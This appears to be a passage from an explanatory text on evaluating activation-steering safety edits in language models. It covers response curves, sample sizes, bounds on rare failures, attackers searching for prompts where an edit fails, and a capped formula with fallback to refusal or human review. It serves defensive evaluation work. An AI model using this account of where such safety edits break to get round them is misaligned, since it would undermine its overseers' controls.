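Anyone relying on linear edits for safety would need a response curve for each input, since an average can hide the failures that matter most. If an edit raises the share of safe answers from 70% to 85%, it may have fixed 15 prompts in every 100 and broken none, or fixed 25 and broken 10. For free text, each point on a curve requires several answers to the same prompt. Even with 20 answers, an estimate of a true 50% rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Testing 300 prompts at nine edit strengths with 20 answers each takes 54,000 answers, which is a lot for an academic group but manageable for a large developer.

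Detecting rare failures also takes many prompts. If an edit works on all n randomly chosen prompts, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below about 1% therefore takes 300 prompts without a failure, and showing that it is below about 0.1% takes 3,000. For a service with a million similar requests a day, even a 0.1% rate could mean 1,000 failures daily. Random sampling is also weak evidence of how an edit will hold up against attackers, who search for prompts on which it fails, so testing for misuse has to include a deliberate search for the worst cases.

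The ability tests should include long answers and multi-step problems, and the developer should repeat the model's other safety tests with the edit applied. Testing unrelated vectors of the same length would show how much of any change is specific to the edit. After choosing a strength, the developer has to test it again on new questions, where many of Raj's strictest settings failed.

Finally, the claim needs an upper limit, set below the lowest strength that caused unacceptable damage on any tested input. Adaptive edits need a limit too. The capping formula makes a larger change the further an activation has drifted, with no maximum. A developer could add one, L:

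h′ = h + v·min(max(τ − h·v, 0), L)

If the minimum τ is 10 and an edit can shift an activation by at most L = 8, an activation at 4 would still move to 10, but one at −20 would move only to −12. An activation that far from normal would remain below the minimum, so the system should treat the edit as a failure and hand the request to another safeguard, such as a refusal or a human reviewer.
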